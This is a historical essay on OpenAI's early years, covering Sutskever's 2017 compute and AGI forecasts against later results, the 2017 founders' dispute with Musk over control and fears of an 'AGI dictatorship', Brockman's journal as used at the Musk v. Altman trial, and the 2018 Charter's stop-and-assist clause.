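He listed four things OpenAI had to do to be in the business of building safe AGI. It had to get the best results in the field every year, expand from 600 graphics processors (GPUs) to 5,000 as soon as possible, grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. None of the four is safety research, although elsewhere in the email he reported on work to stop people from fooling image-recognition systems.

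In January 2016, Sutskever warned of an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". Eighteen months later, he wanted OpenAI to have that kind of hardware lead. This follows from his argument, because if AGI arrives once the right algorithm runs on enough hardware, the owner of the most hardware is best placed to gain a unilateral advantage. The email also asked OpenAI's main donor for money, and talks about funding soon followed.

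### How fast computing power grew

OpenAI published its study *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. It had grown more than 300,000-fold in total, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it only 7-fold.

That matches the rate in Sutskever's email, but he was predicting how fast hardware would improve. The study attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

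Individual chips improved much more slowly. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's V100, released in June 2017, was about six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as the previous year's P100. That jump may have encouraged Sutskever. But four years later, the fastest chip in Epoch's data was only 2.6 times as fast as the V100, a slower improvement than even the traditional pace.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, about half of it from adding chips and half from better ones. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

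| What grew | Growth per year | Growth over four years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware speed, in Sutskever's forecast | 10× | 10,000× |
| Compute in the largest training runs, 2012–2018 (OpenAI) | about 10× | about 10,000× |
| Compute for leading language models, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5× | 625× |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 2.5× | 39× |
| Speed of a single chip (Epoch AI) | 1.36× | 3.4× |

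The source of this growth affects who can control AGI. Most of it requires spending more money, and only large companies can keep up. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the AI computing power in their data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. If each chip had instead become 10,000 times faster at the same price, a university could have afforded an enormous amount of compute by 2021.

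OpenAI eventually got the increase Sutskever wanted. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip about eight times as fast as the V100. Even if all 600 GPUs OpenAI had in July 2017 were brand-new V100s, that is a more than 20,000-fold increase. But it took more than eight years, about twice as long as he had forecast.

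Overnight experiments have also become much more powerful than they were a few years ago. GPT-3, from 2020, took two weeks to train, but Epoch AI calculates that xAI's supercomputer Colossus could train it in under two hours. Labs mostly use the extra power to train bigger models, as one would expect from Sutskever's rule about shorter experiments. Training times for leading language models have also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to level off at around nine months, when it would make more sense to wait for better chips and methods. During a run that lasts months, staff have many chances to test the half-trained system, which they wouldn't have if it trained overnight.

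### How the forecasts turned out

Sutskever expected four milestones within three years, by July 2020. He thought robotics would be "completely solved", AIs would prove "a long-standing unproven theorem" and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing, though none would pass the Turing test.

AIs began to win programming competitions consistently about five or six years after his deadline. In 2024 an OpenAI system placed in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). A year later, only five of the 330 contestants beat the company's system. In July 2026 another OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals and solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists could (Understanding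 AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). A system described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) then scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 Olympiad problems, ahead of the best human's 498.27. In this one skill, AI went from the middle of a field of gifted teenagers to beating the best adults in about two years, which is very fast, but anyone following the contests could see it happening.

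The theorem also took nearly six years longer than he expected. In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. (A conventional theorem-proving program had settled the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, in 1996, but Sutskever presumably meant systems that learn.)

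In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Scott Alexander imagined a cow-level AI getting that far in only a month, but real AI systems improved in public for years first.

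Sutskever's most accurate predictions were about chatbots. GPT-3 could hold a plausible conversation when OpenAI released it in June 2020, although the public took little notice until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He was also right that no chatbot would pass the Turing test by 2020. But GPT-3 and ChatGPT learned mainly from text, and he had expected the crucial algorithm to come from agents competing in simulations.

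Sutskever was furthest off on robotics. On 20 July 2017 he emailed Musk that a robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube in simulation and that a physical one would do so in September. In December 2018, Altman still listed the cube among demonstrations planned for the following quarter. OpenAI showed a physical hand solving it in October 2019, but the hand usually failed on the hardest scrambles. Robots in 2026 still can't do most of the manual work that people do. In the same email, Sutskever promised that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an AI, by the end of August 2017, but researchers still haven't solved them.

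Sutskever's forecast for AGI itself was too early, but perhaps only by a few years. When his 2023–2025 window closed, Legg still thought that even a minimal AGI was probably two years away. Sutskever also had "reason to believe" that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, at $7 billion, and found that the cost of leading systems was nearly doubling every year. On that trend, the largest system would have passed $10 billion before the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6 billion on compute in 2024 alone. Sutskever's figure was too low if he meant all the hardware a lab would buy along the way, but it could still prove right if he meant only the machines for the final successful run.

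### Dota and the staff's expectations

Sutskever was more accurate about Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. In June 2017 he said OpenAI's bot would master the one-against-one version within a month, and on 11 August the bot beat the world's best players at it. He expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger.

By the following spring, the five-player bots were doing better than OpenAI had anticipated. On 23 April 2018, after talking to Altman, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the lab, wrote to Musk that the sharp rise in the bots' performance was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. She was relaying Altman's account of his staff, so the email is weak evidence of how many people were worried or how much their estimates had changed. She didn't mention what anyone expected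 to happen after AGI.

The bots' success was a poor guide to when AGI would arrive. A computer can simulate Dota completely and run it at high speed, so the bots could learn from far more games than a person could play. As Karnofsky had pointed out to Tallinn in 2011, nobody can simulate the whole world that way. Dota was better evidence that adding compute could greatly improve an existing method. If AGI needed few new ideas, that would be a good reason to expect it sooner. But progress through added compute would also make an overnight surprise less likely, because people can watch a system improve as they add hardware. OpenAI's bots beat the world champions in April 2019, in a version of the game with a limited choice of characters. By then they had trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

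## Fear of DeepMind and the fight over control of OpenAI, 2016–2018

Musk worried about who would build AGI first while OpenAI's researchers were studying what it would require. By 2017 the founders were planning a company rich enough to compete with Google, and they fell out over who would control it. Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that he could end up with the kind of power OpenAI was meant to prevent DeepMind from gaining.

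### Musk on DeepMind

In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new researchers. One of the people OpenAI wanted was getting $165,000 a year in cash and $600,000 in stock from Google. Musk told him to go higher, because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

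This is the same fear as the "one ring" in Musk's November 2015 email. It is about control, and he wrote nothing here about how quickly DeepMind's AI might improve. Hassabis at times favoured a single dominant project, but the phrase is Musk's, and no published document shows Hassabis describing DeepMind's aims that way.

Another 2016 email was about a dinner with Hassabis that Musk called "extremely alarming", held before OpenAI's founding. Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind was playing the Super Bowl while they were playing the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies chase toys around a model football pitch. Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* also reports Brockman's testimony that Musk was "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis. The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at one dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil.

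In December 2016 Musk emailed colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast. He wrote that founding OpenAI as a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the "sense of urgency is not as high". The Verge lists the email as Exhibit 559 at the trial. Musk's fear of a single winner had become an argument for moving faster, about seven months before the founders began serious talks on a for-profit company.

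Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher who had reported directly to Hassabis, rejected this picture when the emails came out in November 2024. "Most of what is said about DeepMind in these letters is absolute rubbish," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said he and his colleagues were simply scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it, and that they had opened their labs to these people, "especially Elon", who had abused their openness.

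De Freitas knew the lab far better than Musk did, although by 2024 he worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, and was defending his own past work. His reply is good evidence of what DeepMind's scientists thought they were doing, but it doesn't settle who would have controlled an AGI they built. Google owned their work and could have ended up with sole control of the technology even if none of them wanted that.

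### Plans for a company

On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever forecast that OpenAI might wake up one day to find that AGI had arrived, Brockman told Shivon Zilis that Musk had said a non-profit was definitely the right structure early on but might not be any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

A week later Musk sent them a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and set out a three-stage path: a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and then a "government project" at an unspecified date ("when: ??").

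The rest of Brockman's message is redacted, so his reasons for the last stage are unknown. A government might protect the work from spies better than a start-up could, and voters can remove a government. But government control would also put AGI under a single owner with an army. This was far from what the founders had told the public in 2015, that they wanted AI spread as widely as was safe.

Musk called a meeting on 11 August, the day OpenAI's bot beat the best Dota players, to take "the next step for OpenAI". He wrote that "this is the triggering event", probably meaning the victory. He could also put pressure on OpenAI by withholding donations. Later that month Jared Birchall, who managed his money, told him he had held back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told Birchall to keep holding it back.

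### The one non-negotiable term

Brockman and Sutskever discussed the plan with Zilis in late August, and on the 28th she sent Musk seven questions they still had. Most concerned ordinary business matters, such as how many hours he would work and how to divide the shares. They would accept him giving more time and having more control, or less of both, but not having more control for less time.

Zilis described only one item as non-negotiable, "an ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". They wanted a guarantee that power over the company would be spread out after an initial period of two to three years, whatever happened to them personally. They were flexible about the initial period, and Zilis thought they would accept "near full control" by Musk if he worked five to ten hours a week and a wider group could overrule him in extreme cases.

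Sutskever's earliest date for AGI was July 2021. If the company had started in autumn 2017, the three years would have ended in autumn 2020, so by his estimate Musk's control would probably have lapsed before AGI arrived. But the gap was less than a year, which is small for such an uncertain forecast, and nothing in Zilis's notes indicates that anyone had compared the two dates.

Musk answered within ten minutes that this was very annoying and that Zilis should encourage them to start a company. "I've had enough," he wrote, but the talks resumed.

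### Shares and votes

By early September Brockman understood Musk to be "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the company. That month Brockman and Sutskever proposed a table of shareholdings (Exhibit 153) that gave Musk 51.20%, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman 11.01% each, and everybody else nearly 16% in total. In August Zilis had thought Sutskever and Brockman would settle for a little more than a tenth of Musk's stake, but their proposal gave each of them more than a fifth of it.

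The number of board seats mattered more. Sutskever suggested that Musk have three seats and the other three founders one each, which would have let either side block the other. On 13 September Musk asked for the right to appoint four members. This would have given him a four-to-three majority at the start, and he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

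He expected the board to grow to 12 people, or 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". His four seats would then count for less:

| Size of board | Musk's four seats | All four founders' seven seats |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 88% |
| 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 16 | 25% | 44% |

Musk wrote that on a 16-member board, the founders would together have 7 votes and he would have 25% influence, the least he was comfortable with. He thought that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, the founders should probably lose.

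This would have limited Musk's power only if the board grew. Under his rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven that meant six votes, so any two of his four appointees could have kept newcomers out and preserved his majority indefinitely. The other three founders could also have blocked newcomers, which would have stopped Musk from packing the board with allies but left him in charge. He may well have intended to let the board grow, but the proposal didn't require him to.

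Musk told the jury in 2026 that he had meant his majority stake to shrink quickly as new investors came in, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Altman, however, testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports. Altman also recalled that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much but "maybe I should pass it to my children".

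Both men had a lot at stake when they testified. The 2017 documents are consistent with both accounts. Musk wrote that his control would change quickly, and Brockman and Sutskever asked for an ironclad guarantee, which they apparently never got.

### "Honest Thoughts"

A certificate of incorporation for the new company is dated 15 September. Five days later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. The two had been about to make their final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake by keeping quiet about several concerns for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

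They told Musk that the planned structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. They feared that as the company made real progress towards AGI, he would keep his control "despite current intent to the contrary".

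They also argued that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could "become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could build another that avoided the possibility.

The argument's main strength is that it doesn't require Musk to be a bad person. People's intentions change, and an heir can replace the person who controls a company. The argument applies to Hassabis only as far as Google's structure gave him that kind of control, and Google could dismiss him. By that standard, Hassabis, whom they feared, was more constrained than Musk would have been at the new company.

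Sutskever and Brockman were almost as blunt about Altman in the email. They praised him for being a counterweight to Musk and for standing his ground on long-term control of AGI. But they hadn't been able to trust his judgement fully because they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system tries to minimise. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals.

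They also criticised themselves for letting the thought of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pressing the question of control because they thought their shares were good enough. They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

Musk replied nine minutes later. He called the email "the final straw" and told them to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Within the hour he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer available. Altman answered the next morning in one line: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In the published emails, neither man responded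 to the point about dictatorship.

Zilis told Musk on 22 September that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages had seemed to him inconsistent and at times childish. Altman was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. She also passed on that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger donation if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Holden had not firmly committed. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* identifies him as Holden Karnofsky, who was on OpenAI's board and whose organisation, Open Philanthropy, had granted it $30 million that year.

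This is Zilis's summary of Altman's account of Karnofsky's objection, and it doesn't include a reason. In 2011 Karnofsky had told Tallinn that he worried most about what the first person to switch on an AGI might do with it. That worry would be a reason to oppose the deal, but he could equally have disliked donating to a charity that was about to become a business.

### Brockman's journal

The founders went back to the non-profit without settling who should control it. By OpenAI's account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October what Musk would accept as proof that they were committed to the non-profit. He asked for two extra seats on the board, a promise that they would not quit for a time, and an agreement not to recruit its staff if they left. A few weeks later Musk began urging them to merge OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman wrote his private notes of 6 November while they were deciding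 how to answer, and both sides relied on the notes at the trial.

Musk's lawyers quoted the lines by Brockman that sound most like a confession. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they turned it into a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also called it "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, who saw substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances".

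OpenAI read the same lines as a refusal to lie. It said Brockman was explaining why he and Sutskever could not accept Musk's terms, and that they never did. The fuller notes partly support this. They include a ranked list of options: a company with a suitable control structure, a well-funded non-profit, and quitting to do their own thing. Elsewhere Brockman wrote that they would have preferred the company but preferred the non-profit to Tesla. Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

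Other lines in Brockman's journal are harder for OpenAI to explain. He predicted that Musk would say, "correctly", that they had been less than honest about still wanting a company, just without him. OpenAI answers that Musk and his staff already knew of this preference. Local News Matters reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal in January 2026 when she refused to dismiss the case before trial. Brunson, an outside legal expert, told Fortune (2026) that it was still hard to see how Musk had been defrauded unless someone had explicitly promised him that OpenAI would never create a for-profit subsidiary.

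Brockman's private notes show that he was still thinking about control. In another entry, which Big Technology quotes, he asked whether he and his colleagues really wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", but also noted that Musk was famous, rich and smart. Zilis had told him that Musk would not give up on Mars, and on 6 November Brockman wondered why Musk wouldn't put his own fortune into OpenAI if he believed that AGI would come first and "be the craziest thing".

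Brockman's question is a fair test of how strongly Musk held his beliefs, because someone who was sure that one company was about to take control of the future would have little reason to save for a city on another planet. But Musk may have thought the danger was likely rather than certain, or that his money would make no difference against Google's.

### Karpathy's email and Musk's exit

At the end of January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla the previous June, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that without immediate and dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". He also rejected a plan to raise money by selling digital tokens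 to the public, which OpenAI says he had supported two weeks earlier.

That night Karpathy estimated that DeepMind might be spending half a billion dollars a year, which Google's parent company could easily afford out of a yearly profit of about $20 billion. He argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete. If it kept publishing anyway, it "might in fact be making things worse", since Google could immediately copy any advance and run it on far more computers. He also argued that building a product to sell would distract OpenAI from research, and that investors might push it in the wrong direction.

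Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish a self-driving system in two or three years, Tesla would sell far more cars, and the revenue would pay for AI research. He saw no other option that might reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". Musk forwarded the proposal and said Karpathy was exactly right. He wrote that even with Tesla, the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small, though not zero.

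Karpathy was right about the cost, and his point about publishing is a good one if computing power matters most. He was wrong that Tesla was the only source of money. By 2026 OpenAI was worth roughly $730 billion, according to Fortune, while Tesla's self-driving system took much longer than three years. His plan would also have put OpenAI inside a company Musk ran, four months after Sutskever and Brockman had refused to give Musk control. They had objected in September that Tesla's duty to make money for shareholders didn't match OpenAI's mission.

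Brockman's reply to Musk, sent an hour before Karpathy's email, proposed expanding OpenAI instead. Brockman also ranked survival above winning, which Musk did not do in his emails: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that communist rule was preferable to nuclear war, and said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end. On this view, a DeepMind victory would be bad but tolerable.

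Musk left the board in February. OpenAI told the public that he was avoiding a conflict of interest with Tesla, which was true but incomplete. His texts with Zilis from that month show that he planned to "actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla", and he expected OpenAI to have little chance of being a serious force if he focused on AI at Tesla. According to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, Altman testified that Musk had offered to let him run the Tesla unit, and that the offer felt like a "vague, lightweight threat".

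### Slowing Hassabis down

In the same exchange of texts, Exhibit 761, Zilis made a plea about Hassabis, which PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* dates to 16 February 2018. She wrote that there was a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down", and that slowing him was the only action she saw as certain to do good. She thought Musk underestimated his ability to influence Hassabis "directly or otherwise slow him down". Musk doubted he could do so meaningfully and suggested a phone call.

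Zilis didn't explain in the texts how Musk might slow Hassabis, or what Hassabis would do if nobody slowed him. Delaying the leader would give others time to catch up, which would help if the danger is one party getting too far ahead. But it wouldn't improve safety unless somebody used the extra time, and it could put a less careful lab in the lead.

Some of what she knew about DeepMind was gossip. In July she told Musk a rumour from Altman and another friend that some of Hassabis's inner group met in a London coffee shop without their phones so that he could not spy on them. People at OpenAI were competing with DeepMind for staff and had reason to enjoy such stories.

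In November 2018, Musk told Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and hoped that Tesla had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". On 26 December he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's probability of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," he wrote, referring to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He linked to an article about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess.

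OpenAI's later success doesn't quite refute Musk's 0% estimate, which applied only if the lab's resources stayed the same. The following March, OpenAI set up a company with a cap on investors' returns, and it went on to raise the billions. But 0% was never reasonable for a lab that was already looking for investors. When Altman defended his plan, Musk told him to "always overestimate competitors", the same rule he had given Sutskever in 2016, so this forecast may be deliberately pessimistic too.

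### What an AGI dictatorship would require

Controlling a company does not normally let someone control the world, because rivals copy its products, its staff leave, and governments can fine it or break it up. One person's control of an AI company could become a dictatorship only if AGI gave the company power over everyone outside it, and its lead lasted long enough that nobody could take that power away. In the published emails from 2016 to 2018, Musk, Sutskever and Brockman all assumed both conditions would hold, without arguing for either.

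A fast takeoff would supply both. Suppose Musk's control was due to end after three years and AGI arrived six months before that. If AI doubled in ability every year, the company's system would be about 40% more capable when the three years ended, and a court could still make him hand over power. If it doubled every week, the system would have doubled 26 times, making it about 67 million times more capable, and no court could enforce a contract against the person who controlled it. An agreement to share power later, even an ironclad one, is therefore worth much less in a fast takeoff, and Sutskever and Brockman would have needed to limit Musk's power from the first day.

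Sutskever and Brockman came closest to making the argument when they disagreed with Musk about quitting. He had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". Musk was right while progress depended on a few researchers, because the owner could do little without them. But once machines could do the research, the owner would no longer need them. Sutskever and Brockman may have had this in mind, since Sutskever had told Musk two months earlier that AGI could arrive overnight, but they didn't write it down.

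A hardware advantage of the kind Sutskever had asked for in July could also create a lasting lead, though more slowly. In the September email, he and Brockman expected any purchase of the chip start-up Cerebras to go through Tesla. If scarce hardware decided who could build AGI, whoever controlled it could stay ahead of rivals for years without a sudden jump in AI ability. The fear of dictatorship would then be reasonable even in a slow takeoff, though governments and competitors would have more time to act.

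Stuart Russell testified at the trial that the first company to build AGI would gain "a very big advantage" and then pull further and further ahead, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would produce this kind of growing lead. So far the leading labs have stayed within months of one another, which counts against the idea that an early lead in AI grows by itself, but machines have only recently begun to do a large share of AI research.

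### A quarrel over money and titles

A simpler explanation is that four ambitious men were fighting over a valuable company, and that the talk of dictatorship was a respectable way to say no. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle. Musk testified that his co-founders really wanted a company in which they had "as much shareholder ownership as possible".

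There is good evidence that the founders had motives unrelated to takeoff. Brockman's first instinct was to split the shares equally, but he had also written in his journal about a path to a billion dollars, and he confirmed at the trial that such a sum would have made the work worthwhile to him. His stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion. Altman wanted to be chief executive and has been since 2019. He told the jury that he had found Musk's proposed division of the shares frustrating and had wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever. OpenAI says Musk told the others that he deserved a majority and wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

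After Brockman and Sutskever refused to give Musk unilateral control at a meeting in 2017, Brockman feared that Musk was coming round the table to hit him. Musk instead picked up a painting Sutskever had made of a Tesla and stormed out, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk’s case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026).

But greed is a poor explanation for the email of 20 September. By then Sutskever and Brockman had proposed that they each receive 11% of the shares in a company that was already incorporated. They risked those shares and most of OpenAI's funding by raising an issue they could have left alone. In the same email they offered to give up their equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" if working with Musk required it. Three weeks earlier, in a private conversation, they had also said that preventing one-person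 control was their only non-negotiable term, and had left the division of shares open.

Self-interest may still have helped them see the problem, since anyone with absolute control of AGI would also have controlled their jobs. The fear of dictatorship also extended to Altman. Six years after asking him whether AGI was truly his main motivation, Sutskever wrote a memo to OpenAI's board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony reported by Fortune (2026). He then helped remove Altman as chief executive, but Altman returned within five days.

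## The OpenAI Charter, the capped-profit company and GPT-2, 2018–2019

In the email of 31 January 2018 proposing to expand OpenAI, Brockman told Musk that the lab's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he thought, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a non-profit, because its fiduciary duty should be to humanity. He also thought it had to put more effort into safety, give governments trustworthy advice, and benefit other researchers. On safety, he wrote that "we're not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

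Ten weeks later, on 9 April, OpenAI published most of this as its Charter, a one-page statement of principles. The main omission was the promise about the non-profit. OpenAI kept the fiduciary duty to humanity but did not mention its legal form, and wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources". By then, Altman was looking for a way to take investors' money.

Brockman refused to race, but in the same email he planned to go very fast. He wanted custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He believed OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Nobody has solved it since. He had reason to sound ambitious, because he was answering a donor who had told him that day that OpenAI was heading for certain failure. His two positions are compatible if a lab goes fast early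 and stops before the finish, but the lab would have to recognise when to stop.

### The draft and the published Charter

Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April, about six weeks after Musk had left the board. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. The draft already included the stop-and-assist clause and the warning that OpenAI would publish less.

OpenAI changed little in the draft in the final week. It added a preamble admitting that the timeline to AGI was uncertain, and it dropped a word from the definition of AGI. The draft had defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative work", and the published version dropped "creative". A system that could design products and write software, but couldn't drive, cook or clean, might have met the draft's definition but not the published one. Robots have lagged well behind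 software, so the published definition probably puts AGI later, along with any promise that depends on it.

OpenAI also committed to avoiding uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". The phrase is much milder than the "AGI dictatorship" Sutskever and Brockman had warned Musk about the previous September, but the fear is the same. Hard takeoff, which Sutskever had discussed with Musk in 2016, doesn't appear in either version.

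### The promise to stop and assist

In the Charter, OpenAI committed to leaving the AI race under certain conditions, which its founders had not done when they entered it in 2015. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

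The Charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether a rival has reached that point, so OpenAI has to decide. Its leaders would have to conclude that the rival shared their values, that it took safety seriously, that its chances were better than even, and that OpenAI wasn't closer. DeepMind was the obvious candidate in 2018, but less than seven months earlier Sutskever and Brockman had written that they shared Musk's worry about Hassabis becoming a dictator. They could easily have concluded that DeepMind didn't qualify. Still, the promise was public, so employees and critics could try to hold the leaders to it, which they couldn't do with Brockman's private email.

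The trigger in OpenAI's Charter was far from being met when OpenAI wrote it. Hao (2020) reports in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* that half the lab's staff expected AGI within 15 years. A 50% chance over 15 years, spread at a constant rate, is about a 9% chance in any two years.

The clause also assumes that people can see AGI coming. In Sutskever's 2017 forecast, a lab keeps trying algorithms overnight until one works. If that takes three years on average, and each night is as likely as any other, the chance of success within two years is:

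1 − e^(−2/3) ≈ 49%

That chance is just below the trigger and stays there until the lab succeeds, so OpenAI could keep its promise and never have to stop. With an average wait of 2.8 years, the chance is 51%, and OpenAI would have to stop at the start. No one could estimate the wait that precisely, so the clause is of little use against such a surprise. It works better if AI improves in steps that outsiders can follow.

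OpenAI's standing aside would help most if the takeoff after AGI is fast, because a few extra months for the leader to test its system could then matter more than anything OpenAI might build. The clause, like Hassabis's single careful project, therefore suits a slow approach to AGI followed by a fast takeoff.

#### Two labs that both think they lead

Two careful labs could each make OpenAI's promise and still race to the end without breaking it. If both are 18 months from AGI and news of their work takes six months to get out, each sees the other as it was six months ago, when it was 24 months from AGI. Each lab therefore believes it is six months ahead.

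A lab that really trails makes the same mistake:

perceived lead = delay in the news − how far it is actually behind

A lab four months behind thinks it is two months ahead, and it does not discover that it is behind until the gap exceeds six months. The clause is therefore more likely to work when one lab is far ahead than in the close race that Brockman feared.

Each lab could correct for the delay by assuming that its rival has kept working. But it would then have to guess how much progress the rival has made, and staff who want to win have a reason to guess low. The labs could also compare results in private, but that risks helping a competitor that then refuses to stop. An outside judge with access to both labs would be a better solution, but the Charter doesn't provide for one.

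Standing aside would also undo part of OpenAI's original plan. In 2015 the founders hoped that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. If the two leading labs merged, there would be one fewer independent AI among the most advanced, and the combined project would have a longer lead over everyone else. That is closer to the single careful project Hassabis had imagined. The merger might well be safer in a hard takeoff, but who controls the project would matter more.

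### Publishing less

In the Charter's last paragraph, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. This was its first firm public statement of what Sutskever had told Musk in January 2016, though it left out his remark that openness was useful for recruitment.

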